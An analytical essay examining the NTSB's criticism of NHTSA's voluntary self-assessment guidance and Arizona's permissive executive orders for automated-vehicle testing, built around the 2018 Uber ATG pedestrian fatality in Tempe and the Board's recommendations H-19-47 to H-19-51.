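# The NTSB's criticism of NHTSA and Arizona over the testing of automated vehicles

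## The rules for testing self-driving cars in Arizona, 2015 to 2018

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving, at least within set conditions. American companies develop these systems partly by testing them on public roads, usually with a vehicle operator behind the wheel who must watch the road and take over when the system fails. On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG) was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed a pedestrian. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes, criticised how Uber ATG ran its tests. It also criticised the federal government, acting through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and the state of Arizona, both of which could have overseen the tests. Whether that criticism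 is fair depends a good deal on which rules were in force at the time and who could have made others.

### Who regulates the car, and who the driver

Congress has charged the NTSB with investigating transport accidents, determining their probable causes and issuing safety recommendations, which the recipients may decline. The NTSB cannot make rules or decide legal liability, and federal law keeps its crash reports out of civil suits for damages. Its mandate also includes evaluating how well other government agencies protect safety, according to its report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). An investigation of a single death can therefore properly lead to recommendations to a regulator.

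NHTSA, part of the US Department of Transportation, has binding powers. It writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, the minimum performance rules for new vehicles and their equipment. Manufacturers certify their own compliance, and NHTSA then tests vehicles picked from the fleet and pursues the makers of those that fail. It can also order a recall when a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if no standard covers the part. The department's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) explained that NHTSA could not approve a new vehicle or technology in advance. Much of its power over a new technology therefore begins after it is already on the road.

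States license drivers, register vehicles, write and enforce traffic law, and regulate insurance and liability. If NHTSA has set a standard for some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may not impose a different one. NHTSA had set no standard for automated driving, so states still had some legal room to regulate it. But in 2016 and again in 2017, the U.S. Department of Transportation strongly urged them to leave regulation of automated vehicles' performance to the federal government.

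A test car with a human operator does not fit neatly into this scheme. If the software is driving, driving is a function of vehicle equipment, which the federal government regulates, whereas the state is responsible if the operator is the driver. Both descriptions are partly true of a test car, because the software steers and brakes while the operator supervises it and is supposed to step in. The NTSB observed that it may not even be clear who controls such a vehicle, or whether the computer and the person share control. The Department's 2016 policy predicted that as equipment took over driving tasks, federal regulation would come to resemble the licensing of a non-human driver, but no such licence existed in 2018. Arizona could confirm that the operator held an ordinary driving licence, and NHTSA could confirm that the car met the standards for conventional cars. These facts did little to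 establish whether the software was fit for a public road or whether the operator would keep watching it.

Uber ATG's car illustrates how little the federal standards covered. It was a factory-built 2017 Volvo XC90 that met every applicable standard, and it still met them after the company added cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and computers. The XC90 also came with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber ATG switched off whenever its own system was in control. The NTSB found that this broke no standard either, because no federal rule then required a car to have those features. NHTSA also had no standard or proposed test procedure for an ADS. The existing standards would have been an obstacle if Uber ATG had built a car without a steering wheel or pedals, because several of them are based on the assumption that a human driver needs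 such controls. The company avoided this problem by keeping the Volvo's cabin as it was.

### Federal guidance, from 2016 to 2018

NHTSA filled the gap with nonbinding guidance. The Department of Transportation published the first version in September 2016, under Secretary Anthony Foxx, and said it had chosen guidance over formal rulemaking because it was faster. The guidance covered systems at Levels 3 to 5 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system needs no human help within set conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere. The NTSB later classified the Uber ATG system as one intended to operate at Level 4.

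The 2016 policy centred on a "Safety Assessment" letter, in which a company would report to NHTSA on 15 areas. For each area, the company would mark that it met the guidance, that it did not, or that the area did not apply, and an authorised official would sign and date each answer. NHTSA expected the letter at least four months before a company began testing a new automated feature on public roads, and a new letter whenever a significant update changed the system. The reporting was voluntary at first, but the U.S. Department of Transportation wrote that it might be "made mandatory through a future rulemaking" and listed such a rule among its next steps.

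The same document contained a model policy for states. Under it, each state would name a lead agency and require companies to apply before testing. An application would include a safety and compliance plan, a summary of operator training, and proof of at least $5 million in insurance or equivalent cover. The agency could ask for changes, keep test cars away from places such as school zones, and suspend a company that did not follow its own plan. The federal policy covered tests with a person in the car and was available eighteen months before the crash, but Arizona did not adopt it.

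The tone changed after the change of administration in January 2017. In written testimony that March, NHTSA (2017) described the letters as its means of building public trust in its oversight while exercising "regulatory humility". In September 2017 the Department, now under Secretary Elaine Chao, replaced the 2016 policy altogether. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* offered what it called a "nonregulatory approach", built on 12 safety areas:

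- system safety, meaning a design process that looks for hazards and plans for malfunctions
- the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the company designed the system
- detection of objects and events, and the response to them
- fallback to a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, when something goes wrong
- validation methods
- the human-machine interface
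- cybersecurity
- crashworthiness
- behaviour after a crash
- data recording
- consumer education and training
- compliance with federal, state and local laws

NHTSA had dropped privacy, ethical considerations, and registration and certification from the list. *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*, a commentary from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed all three cuts. It argued that privacy is the Federal Trade Commission's responsibility, that registration is the states' responsibility, and that there is no consensus on the ethics of automated driving. These points are reasonable, and none of the three areas has much to do with the crash in Tempe.

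The changes to the report itself seem more important. In 2016 the Department had wanted the letters to help NHTSA monitor automated vehicles. In 2017 the report was renamed the "Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment" and became a document for the public, particularly states and consumers. A company could still acknowledge that it had considered an area during development, or that the area did not apply, but the guidance dropped the option of admitting that it did not meet the guidance. It also dropped the request for an official's signature and the plan to make the assessments mandatory. The U.S. Department of Transportation added that it had no mechanism to compel a report, that companies need not delay testing to write one, and that the assessments were "not subject to Federal approval". NHTSA published a *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template* to help companies, but it included an example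 for only one of the 12 areas, crashworthiness.

The Department's loose wording is clearest in the guidance on monitoring drivers, which falls under the human-machine interface. The Department recognised that a person who is not driving has trouble staying alert enough to take over quickly. It said companies were "encouraged to consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor the driver's engagement. A company could fully comply by considering a monitoring system and deciding against it. The passage does not define adequate monitoring or specify how long a glance away from the road is too long.

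This vagueness predated 2017, since the 2016 policy used almost the same words for Level 3 systems. Yet in 2016 the U.S. Department of Transportation was much firmer about Level 2 driver-assistance systems, in which software steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road throughout. It told manufacturers to place significant emphasis on the risk that people would grow complacent, trusting the automation too much and no longer supervising it, and to develop effective countermeasures. An operator testing a Level 4 prototype is in much the same position as a Level 2 driver, because the prototype may fail at any moment without warning. But the Department based its advice on what a system was designed to do, which a prototype cannot yet do reliably.

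NHTSA also softened its advice to states. In 2016 it said each state "should" have an application process for tests. The next year it said states could "consider" one, and it did not expect that they would necessarily need any new processes or requirements.

The third version, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Preparing for the Future of Transportation*, came out in October 2018, seven months after the crash. Better known by its subtitle, *Automated Vehicles 3.0*, it extended the policy to trucks, buses and roads and left the 2017 guidance in place. The Department again preferred voluntary guidance to "regulations that could stifle innovation", and it defended this preference on safety grounds. Motor vehicle crashes had killed 37,133 people in the United States in 2017, and the Department attributed 94 per cent of serious crashes at least in part to drivers. Real-world testing finds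 faults that developers can then fix across a whole fleet. If regulators delayed testing until companies had removed every specific risk, the Department reasoned, they would also delay a much larger reduction in risk. This is a serious argument against waiting for perfect safety, but it does not obviously count against requiring a company to submit a safety plan before it starts testing, which is closer to what the Department itself had intended in 2016 and to what the NTSB would recommend in 2019.

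### Arizona's two executive orders

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, set the state's rules by executive order. Executive Order 2015-09, which took effect on 25 August 2015, allowed companies to test and operate automated vehicles with or without anyone inside. By the NTSB's reading, the only condition on how the system operated was that someone, in the car or elsewhere, should direct the vehicle's movement if necessary. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation* adds that this had to be an employee, contractor or other authorised person with a US driving licence. Ducey did not instruct the Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) to take applications from companies. He told state agencies to support the testing and set up a Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee to advise ADOT and help the technology advance.

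Arizona soon began to promote its light rules. California had required a permit for testing automated vehicles since 2014, and in December 2016 Uber moved its test cars to Arizona after a dispute with California. On 22 December, the Arizona Department of Transportation welcomed the move in its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016), saying that part of what made Arizona ideal for Uber and others was that there were "no special permits or licensing required". Automated vehicles had the same registration requirements as any other vehicle, and nothing in state law prevented anyone from testing them.

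Ducey's reasons were largely economic. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive reported that he saw the technology as a possible economic advantage for his state, and Arizona prided itself on not interfering with companies. California had similarly good roads and mild weather, so regulation was one of the few things Arizona could compete on. The governor's stated aims in March 2018, reported in Yuma News Now's *Governor Ducey Updates Autonomous Vehicle Executive Order*, were to advance the state's position as a national leader in the technology while continuing to protect public safety. According to the same announcement, the 2015 order had told the state to eliminate unnecessary regulations and hurdles, and this policy had earned Arizona a reputation for welcoming innovation. By then Waymo, General Motors and Intel were also testing on Arizona's roads, and *Self-driving cars allowed on Arizona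 roads without human behind the wheel* (Randazzo, 2018) called Arizona the most permissive state for self-driving cars.

Executive Order 2018-04 prompted that article. Ducey issued the order on 1 March 2018, seventeen days before the crash. Waymo had already begun running cars with nobody behind the wheel, and the order dealt mainly with such cars. A company testing without a person in the vehicle had to send ADOT a written statement within 60 days of the start of testing, acknowledging that the vehicle met the federal standards or had an exemption, could reach a minimal risk condition if the system failed, and satisfied the rules on registration, licensing and insurance. The NTSB noted that ADOT had no process for checking these claims. Police could cite the company for a traffic offence if no human was driving.

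The order required companies testing cars with a person inside to comply with federal law, state law and ADOT's regulations and policies. It set no other safety requirements for these cars, so in practice they had to meet the same conditions as ordinary traffic.

Uber ATG always kept at least one operator in its cars, so it never had to file anything. The 2015 order had no application process, and the written statement introduced in 2018 was required only for empty vehicles. The federal self-assessment was optional, and Uber ATG published one and submitted it to NHTSA on 2 November 2018, more than seven months after the crash. No Arizona or federal rule had required it to describe how it trained its operators, how it checked that they were paying attention, or what its software would do in an emergency.

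Ducey's order treated the presence of an operator as sufficient and required nothing specific about the operator's attention. Yet the companies with the least mature software are the most likely to need an operator, and the safety of their tests depends on how well that person does the job. The order's stricter requirements for cars with no one aboard made some sense, since no one in the car could correct a mistake.

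### The crash and the suspension

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, the Volvo was travelling north on Mill Avenue in Tempe at 45 mph, the speed limit, on the second lap of a fixed test route. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. It classified her first as a vehicle, then at different times as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent and that braking within its design limits could no longer prevent it. Uber ATG had designed the system not to brake hard just to lessen the force of an unavoidable crash, and relied on the operator to act instead. The company had earlier cut its test crews from two operators to one. The operator in the Volvo was streaming a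 television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The pedestrian died at the scene. Tests found methamphetamine in the pedestrian's blood at a level that the NTSB considered strongly indicative of impairment, but the Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its force.

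On 26 March Ducey directed ADOT to suspend Uber ATG's testing in the state. He did not change Executive Order 2018-04, and other companies could continue testing with an operator in the car on the same terms.

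## The NTSB's case against NHTSA's voluntary approach, and NHTSA's reply, 2019 to 2021

The NTSB adopted its report on the Tempe crash on 19 November 2019. It gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and it listed Uber ATG's weak safety management, the pedestrian's crossing and insufficient oversight by ADOT as contributing factors. It did not list NHTSA as a factor, but criticised it for a gap in the oversight of testing generally. The NTSB's case against NHTSA therefore depends on whether a different federal policy would make test programmes safer and whether NHTSA could have adopted one, not on whether such a policy would have saved the pedestrian.

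### The Board's argument

Engineers are still working on a developmental ADS and expect it to make errors. The Board reasoned that such a system may one day drive more safely than a person, but until then anyone testing it on public roads needs safeguards against those errors. In December 2018 the Board had told the Department of Transportation that road testing by manufacturers "cannot serve to demonstrate safety" and that a definition of system safety had to come first. Two months earlier the Department had defended road testing because it exposes faults that developers can then fix. Both could be right, since a test can reveal a fault without showing that the car was safe enough to be on the road.

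The case against NHTSA then runs as follows:

1. NHTSA's guidance names 12 safety areas but contains little on how to reach the goals in them, such as how to train operators, supervise them, or judge whether an ADS works safely.
2. Companies need not submit a self-assessment.
3. NHTSA does not evaluate the self-assessments that companies do submit.
4. States therefore lack an effective tool for judging how safely a developer runs its tests.

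The Board concluded that mandatory reports, evaluated by NHTSA, would provide "a uniform, minimal level of assessment" that could help states legislate on testing.

NHTSA could hardly dispute that filing a self-assessment was optional or that the agency approved nothing, because its own guidance said so. The claim about the states is more open to question. California ran its permit system without a federal evaluation, so a state could build its own tool if it wanted one. But Pennsylvania's guidance of July 2018 let developers submit their NHTSA self-assessment in place of a state risk plan, and two applicants did so. At least one state was therefore ready to use the federal report as the Board imagined. If states chose to consult it, a federal evaluation would have been most useful to the 21 that had no rules on ADS testing in June 2019.

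The Board conceded that nobody had a standard measure of an ADS's perception, meaning its ability to detect objects, classify them and predict their paths. Sumwalt (2019), the Board's chairman, likened such a measure to a "vision test" in *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his prepared testimony for a Senate hearing. Without one, the Board wanted a "holistic assessment" of all the relevant safety areas. It did not ask for a performance standard for finished automated vehicles, which it accepted would be complex to write.

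This concession weakens the case somewhat. A holistic review relies on the reviewer's judgement, and the Board did not explain how to weigh good supervision of operators against poor perception, or what the minimum was. But perception was the hardest of the 12 areas to assess. A reviewer needs no new metric to check whether a company has a safety manager, or how often anyone looks at the footage from its in-car cameras.

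### How many companies filed, and what they wrote

Companies were slow to file self-assessments. In November 2017, NHTSA counted 45 companies licensed to test in California and expected the number to reach 60. In January 2018, *Autonomous Car Developer Self-Assessment Fails and Is Dangerous* (Jonston, 2018) relayed a complaint from the campaign group Consumer Watchdog that only Waymo had published one. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 companies had filed, while California had issued 62 permits for testing with an operator. In 2020 the figures were 23 and 66, according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*.

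These pairs of numbers give only a rough rate of compliance, because a company could file without testing in California and a permit holder might do very little driving. Even so, at least 43 of California's 66 permit holders had filed nothing almost three years after NHTSA invited them to. The total has barely grown since. NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index listed 26 companies in August 2026, after the agency removed broken links.

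The reports also varied widely in quality. Ensar Becic, an NTSB investigator, told the Board at its November meeting that some had a good amount of detail while others "read like marketing brochures" (The Truth About Cars, *Regulators, Mount Up*, 2019). The NTSB blamed this on NHTSA, which had given only cursory guidance and neither required the reports nor assessed them.

Few outsiders seem to have studied the reports systematically, and those who have commented on them do not quite agree. Consumer Watchdog's *Companies’ Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments Shows NHTSA’s Voluntary Standards* had likewise compared Waymo's report to a brochure before the crash, though the campaign group already favoured binding rules. Traffic Technology Today compared the first three reports, from Waymo, GM and Ford, and could at least tell from them that all three companies were testing Level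 4 cars within mapped areas of particular cities. EE Times Europe's *AV Safety-Report Scorecard Reveals Gaps in Information* (2021) criticised NHTSA for not requiring companies to report any specific data, let alone in a standard format. The most favourable view comes from a transport think tank, the Eno Center for Transportation, whose *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress* observed that the reports had generally become more informative over time and rated BMW's among the most thorough.

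NHTSA was partly responsible for the self-assessments' resemblance to marketing. In 2019 slides published by NIST, the federal standards institute, NHTSA told companies that a self-assessment was an opportunity to "showcase their approach to safety, without revealing IP". A company that responded with a glossy brochure was doing roughly what NHTSA had suggested. Making self-assessments compulsory would produce more brochures unless someone also checked them, which is why the Board made two recommendations, one to require the assessments and one to evaluate them.

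### The recommendations and the Board members' criticism

In Safety Recommendation H-19-47, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment report from every entity testing or intending to test a developmental ADS on public roads. In H-19-48, it asked NHTSA to set up a process for "ongoing evaluation" of the reports and to determine whether the plans include "appropriate safeguards" for testing, "including adequate monitoring of vehicle operator engagement, if applicable". The monitoring clause directly addresses the failure in Tempe. Under the existing guidance, a company only had to consider whether monitoring was reasonable.

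Jennifer Homendy, a Board member appointed by President Trump, was the harshest critic at the meeting. She said NHTSA had "put technology advancement here before saving lives", called its approach "laughable", and proposed renaming its 2017 guidance, subtitled *A Vision for Safety*, "A Vision For Lax Safety". The Nation Thailand also reported that she said "should" and "encourage" are very different from words that impose a requirement.

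That last remark is accurate, and it applies to nearly every page of the guidance. The charge that NHTSA put technology ahead of lives is less fair. NHTSA was holding back from regulation because it thought the technology had "tremendous life-saving potential", in the words of the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, so it was weighing lives that automation might save later against risks to people on the road now. One can agree with the Board that NHTSA got the balance wrong and still reject that charge.

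The vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, filed a concurring statement on 25 November. He called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and wrote that the Board had "chastised" NHTSA for failing to give the states definitive leadership on testing. Because federal guidance was only advisory, he argued, safety depended on whether a company was willing to follow it or a state wanted to do more. He acknowledged that encouraging innovation while preserving safety is complex, but told NHTSA to "put safety first and technology advancement second". He answered the objection that rules would soon be out of date by saying that regulators can change them as the technology evolves. His call for "appropriate safety regulation" went further than the two recommendations, which would require companies to describe their safeguards but would not prescribe any.

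### NHTSA's reply

In a brief first public response, NHTSA promised to review the recommendations and reminded the public that every vehicle on the road required "a fully attentive operator at all times", according to Claims Journal, an insurance publication. Uber ATG's car did require one, but no federal rule made the company check that its operators were attentive. On 20 November James Owens, NHTSA's acting administrator, told senators that the agency feared stifling innovation if it went too far in regulating an evolving technology, according to Transport Topics' *Senate Panel Says NHTSA Lax on Autonomous Regulation*.

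The NTSB (2019) formally sent NHTSA the recommendations on 11 December and asked for a reply within 90 days. NHTSA (2020) declined both for the time being in a two-page letter from Owens on 6 March. Owens wrote that NHTSA was "not aware of any consensus" among developers on how to evaluate the information in the self-assessments from a safety perspective. He said the agency and the developers were still working towards objective and practicable ways to evaluate development, testing and safety performance. In the meantime, he argued, voluntary disclosure was the "best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, and a requirement to report would not be appropriate "at this time".

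According to the rest of the letter, NHTSA had already published two rounds of guidance and a template, and had encouraged the industry to develop consistent testing protocols and manage the risks of road tests, which it considered necessary. Owens said NHTSA shared the Board's concern about testing on public roads and would re-examine the recommendations when there was "greater understanding and consensus". He asked the Board to grade the reply "Open-Acceptable" for both recommendations.

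The argument from consensus has some force against H-19-48. If experts disagree about what makes an ADS safe, federal reviewers may reach arbitrary verdicts or give undeserved reassurance about a weak programme. But the argument is a weak reason to reject H-19-47, because NHTSA could have collected the reports before anyone agreed on how to grade them. Reports from every developer might even have helped to produce the consensus that NHTSA was waiting for. The letter's only other objection to compulsory filing is that voluntary disclosure was quicker, and the filing figures do not support that claim.

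Some parts of the subject were also more settled than Owens's letter suggested. SAE International had published guidelines for road-testing prototype systems in March 2015. They contained no performance criteria or test procedures, but the NTSB noted that they covered the training and oversight of operators in some detail. The letter mentions the monitoring of operators only where it repeats the Board's words at the start. That monitoring was the part of H-19-48 closest to the cause of the crash, and probably the part NHTSA could have acted on soonest. Waiting for developers to agree also gives the companies that would have to report a large say in when reporting begins.

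### The grade and the rejoinder

The Board graded the response to both recommendations "Open—Unacceptable Response". The NTSB (2021) repeated its case on 1 February 2021, in comments on a possible federal framework for ADS safety. NHTSA had said that companies carried out rigorous engineering and safety analysis, and planned how to reduce the risks, before they tested on public roads. The Board called this picture "probably unrealistic". It had found serious deficiencies in how Uber ATG managed risk in Tempe. It said NHTSA's reliance on general, voluntary guidance showed "a willingness to let manufacturers and operational entities define safety".

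Its other example was a minor crash in Las Vegas involving a highly automated shuttle on its first day of operation. The shuttle had no steering wheel, so its operator, Keolis North America, had to file a declaration to import it. Keolis told NHTSA that a trained attendant would always be aboard, in a position to take control if necessary, and that the vehicle was fully equipped for manual operation. The NTSB found that the attendant could not easily reach the manual controller, which made it harder for him to intervene before the crash.

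The shuttle is good evidence that companies do not always test as carefully as NHTSA supposed. But it also raises a doubt about mandatory self-assessments, because Keolis had filed a mandatory declaration with NHTSA that gave a misleading picture of what the attendant could do. A reviewer who read only the declaration would probably have been satisfied. To catch the problem, NHTSA would have had to ask where the controller was kept or send someone to look, and the Board's recommendations do not mention inspections.

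NHTSA had since launched AV TEST, a website on which companies could voluntarily share information about their tests. The Board found the companies' reports there "generally devoid of technical and safety-relevant information". It now said a federal evaluation would set a minimum level of safety that developers could achieve and that states could use when deciding whether to allow tests.

### Whether NHTSA could demand reports or approve them

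NHTSA said in its March 2020 letter that requiring reports would be inappropriate at the time, but it did not claim that the law prevented it from doing so. The Department had planned such a rule in 2016, so when it later said it had no mechanism to compel a report, it most likely meant only that nobody had written the rule.

Later events support this reading. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes that NHTSA "is not a permitting agency" but has nonetheless required companies to report certain crashes through its Standing General Order. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) says the requirement dates from 2021 and is mainly meant to spot possible defects and enforce recalls. The order does not completely settle the matter, because a crash report bears directly on whether a vehicle is defective, while a safety plan written before testing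 is less closely tied to NHTSA's power over defects. A company might have challenged a demand for such a plan.

NHTSA would also have had to justify the cost. Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Committee Looks at Federal Roles in AV Safety* explains that the U.S. Department of Transportation must answer NTSB recommendations in writing but need not adopt them. It also says that regulators must weigh costs against benefits when they write safety rules, whereas the NTSB need not do so when it recommends them. Writing the reports looks like a modest amount of work. In a 2025 paperwork request, the department allowed 2,400 hours for four self-assessments, or 600 hours each, which would be a burden for a very small start-up but not for Uber. NHTSA would have had to bear the cost of evaluating the reports, which neither agency estimated.

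Requiring approval before testing would be a much larger change to a system built on self-certification. If NHTSA only evaluated safety plans, it could criticise a weak one while the tests went on, and leave the state to decide whether to stop them. An approval requirement would keep a company's cars off the road until NHTSA decided, and NHTSA would have to decide without an agreed measure of how well the software perceives its surroundings. Approval could also look like a federal endorsement, which NHTSA's index of self-assessments expressly disclaims. Because NHTSA had no power to approve new technology in advance, a general approval system would probably need an act of Congress.

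The Board was not consistent about whether it wanted evaluation alone or approval as well. H-19-48 asks for evaluation and a determination about safeguards, and does not mention approval. Sumwalt's draft testimony also refers to "ongoing evaluation". But the corresponding passage of the final report refers to "evaluation and approval by NHTSA", and Becic told a conference in 2020 that "such approval" would be a minimal safeguard. Claims Journal understood the Board to want no testing until regulators had approved it. This inconsistency did not help the Board's case, because it made a request that NHTSA could probably have met sound impossible to meet.

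### What a report from Uber ATG would have shown

Uber ATG filed its self-assessment in November 2018. If it had filed one earlier, under the 2017 guidance, it could have made itself look reasonably careful by truthfully reporting that it trained its operators, banned them from using phones, and had cameras facing the driver's seat in its cars. But the company rarely checked the footage, and it followed its drug-testing policy so sporadically that the operator in the crash had never taken a test. The guidance would not have required Uber ATG to mention either fact.

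Other gaps would have been harder to hide in a written description. Before the crash, Uber ATG had no corporate safety plan, no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations filled that last role without any experience in the field. If the company had needed to describe its approach to system safety, it would have had to invent a plan, admit that it had none, or write in generalities, which a competent reviewer should have noticed. Pennsylvania's transport department, which began reviewing test applications after the crash, asked all six applicants for more documents or clarification before it granted a permit.

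Uber ATG switched to a single operator only about five months before the crash, so a report filed once, at the start of testing, would have described a safer arrangement than the one in use in March 2018. The word "ongoing" in H-19-48 is therefore important, although the Board did not specify how often companies should update their reports or which changes should prompt a new one.

An evaluator who asked how Uber ATG supervised its lone operators could have learned that it hardly did. According to Landsberg's statement, the operator spent 34 per cent of the crash trip looking at her phone, including 23 glances in the last three minutes, and had driven the same route 73 times before. If her earlier trips were similar, a few spot checks of the footage would have exposed the problem. By the time Uber ATG returned to public roads in December 2018, it had put a second operator back in each car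 and installed cameras that sounded an alert and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

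## The NTSB's case against Arizona, and what the state did next, 2018 to 2026

Uber ATG resumed testing in Pennsylvania, not in Arizona. The NTSB noted in November 2019, twenty months after the crash, that other developers could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber ATG had. The Board concluded that Arizona's lack of a "safety-focused application-approval process" at the time of the crash, and its failure to develop one since, showed that the state had fallen short in protecting the public.

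The second half of that finding is more damaging. Before the crash, Pennsylvania, where Uber ATG was also testing, had no guidance for developers either. But Pennsylvania's transport department published some in July 2018, four months after the crash, while Arizona had made no such change. Members of Pennsylvania's task force told investigators that the crash, and the way Uber ATG ran its tests, had significantly influenced the guidance.

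### Why the Board named ADOT and not NHTSA

The Board's statement of probable cause lists ADOT's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing" among the factors that contributed to the crash. It does not list NHTSA, most likely because Arizona had more direct control over the testing. A state can decide who tests on its roads, and Arizona used that power to stop Uber ATG eight days after the crash. NHTSA had no permit to refuse, and a federal evaluation would have helped only a state that was judging developers' plans, which Arizona was not doing in 2018 for cars with an operator.

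The NTSB does not assign blame or legal liability, so the difference does not mean that one agency was guilty and the other innocent. The wording also does not imply that ADOT neglected a duty, since Governor Ducey's executive orders had given it no applications to review. The Board seems to have recognised that the policy came from Ducey, because it sent him its recommendations for Arizona.

The NTSB also criticized NHTSA. Its letters to federal regulators described significant deficiencies in both federal and state oversight of the testing (NTSB, 2021; NTSB, 2023). The Board was willing to name NHTSA as a cause of a crash when it saw a direct link. It listed NHTSA's failure to verify manufacturers' safeguards as a contributing factor in the fatal March 2019 crash of a partially automated Tesla in Delray Beach, Florida. After a very similar crash in 2016, the Board had already asked NHTSA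 for a way to verify those safeguards. By contrast, it issued its recommendations on self-assessments only after the Tempe crash.

### The three recommendations on state oversight

In H-19-49, the Board recommended that Arizona require anyone testing vehicles with an ADS to submit an application. The application would have to detail "a plan to manage the risk associated with crashes and operator inattentiveness" and set out countermeasures to prevent crashes, or make them less severe, under the conditions of the tests. In H-19-50, the Board recommended that the state set up a task group of experts to evaluate these applications before granting a permit.

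Recommendation H-19-51 went to the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents the officials who run vehicle registration and driver licensing. The Board asked it to inform the states about the Tempe crash and encourage them to adopt the same two measures.

The NTSB's recommendations to Arizona, unlike those to NHTSA, clearly call for approval as well as evaluation. A company whose plan failed the experts' review would not get a permit.

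### Uber's Tempe programme under four sets of rules

When Uber ATG's car hit the pedestrian, it had one operator, was on a 45 mph road and had the Volvo's own emergency braking switched off. The following table compares how Arizona's rules, the California and Pennsylvania rules as the NTSB described them, and the Board's proposal would have treated a test under those conditions. Pennsylvania's guidance did not yet exist in March 2018, so its column is hypothetical.

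| | Arizona, March 2018 | California | Pennsylvania, from July 2018 | NTSB proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing before a test with an operator | None | Compulsory permit application | Voluntary permit application | Compulsory permit application |
| One operator at 45 mph | Allowed | Allowed, with specialised training | Allowed only with enhanced training | No fixed rule, but the plan must address inattention |
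| Volvo's braking switched off | Allowed | No listed condition | No listed condition | No fixed rule, but the plan must include countermeasures |
| Reviewer | None | Department of Motor Vehicles | Department of Transportation | Task group of experts |

In Arizona the whole programme passed because the state asked no questions about it.

California would have required Uber ATG to test its system under controlled conditions first and to report crashes. It also required the person in the car to be driving or "actively monitoring" the vehicle. The operator in Tempe would have broken that rule, but she had also broken Uber ATG's own ban on phones, and the company rarely checked its footage. A state rule that no one checked in the car might have worked no better. The Department of Motor Vehicles could ask an applicant for more documents, and an official who did so might have discovered how little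 Uber ATG supervised its operators, though a competent application would probably still have passed.

Pennsylvania's guidance comes closer to addressing the problem. For testing above 25 mph, a developer needed either a second operator in the front seat or evidence of enhanced training for a single one. It also had to describe its measures against fatigue and inattention. Uber ATG could have kept its lone operator by choosing the training, but that might not have helped much. The operator had been watching her phone, and the Board had ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors in the crash. Uber ATG could also have declined to apply, because the permit was voluntary, although all six companies testing in the state had obtained one by the time of the NTSB's report, and all six used two operators.

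The NTSB's proposed application would have forced Uber ATG to explain what would happen if its only operator looked away. Uber ATG had switched off the Volvo's automatic braking because, according to Vice Chairman Landsberg, it was concerned about interference between the two systems' radars. Its own software would not brake hard to soften a crash it could no longer avoid. In both cases the company relied on an operator whom hardly anyone supervised. An expert who read these facts together should have seen that an inattentive operator left the car with very little protection, while a clerk checking them one at a time might have missed it, which is a good argument for H-19-50. The remedy was also feasible, since after the crash Uber ATG and Volvo arranged for the Volvo's braking to work while the automated system was driving.

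Even this review could have failed. Neither recommendation mentions inspections, so Uber ATG might have promised regular checks of the footage and then not done them. The Board also asked Arizona only for a review before it issued a permit, not for the "ongoing" evaluation it wanted from NHTSA. Experts who reviewed the programme at its start would have seen a plan with two people in the car.

The Board admitted that no comprehensive study had measured the effect of state rules on safety, and that California's and Pennsylvania's rules might not be the best approach. It said one California rule could backfire. The state requires companies to report each year how often their systems disengage, which means that either the operator or the software ends the automated driving. A company can report fewer disengagements by making its software less ready to disengage, but the software may then keep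 driving at the edge of what it can safely handle. A more cautious developer, whose system disengages whenever one of several safeguards is missing, will report more disengagements and look worse.

The case for H-19-49 and H-19-50 therefore rests on reasoning from one well-documented crash, not on evidence that states with permits have safer tests. I think that is enough to justify asking companies for a plan, which is little work for them. It is weaker support for any particular rule about speeds or numbers of operators, and the Board did not propose one.

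### Arizona's answer

Later in 2018 Ducey acted on automated vehicle safety without regulating tests. Executive Order 2018-09 created the Institute of Automated Mobility, according to ADOT slides published by UGPTI (2025), a transport research institute in North Dakota. The Arizona Commerce Authority, the state's economic development agency, oversees the mobility institute.

The Arizona Commerce Authority set out the state's thinking most clearly in *Assurance of Safe, Nationwide ADS Integration*, an application for $10 million in federal research money. The application says that more than 600 automated vehicles were operating on Arizona's roads by March 2018, the month of the crash. It calls it "a major advantage" that the state had no restrictions on road testing after an initial consultation with the governor's office and ADOT. Like the U.S. Department of Transportation, the Commerce Authority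 argued that wider testing would bring safer cars sooner. The application also praises NHTSA's voluntary self-assessments for letting developers advance efficiently.

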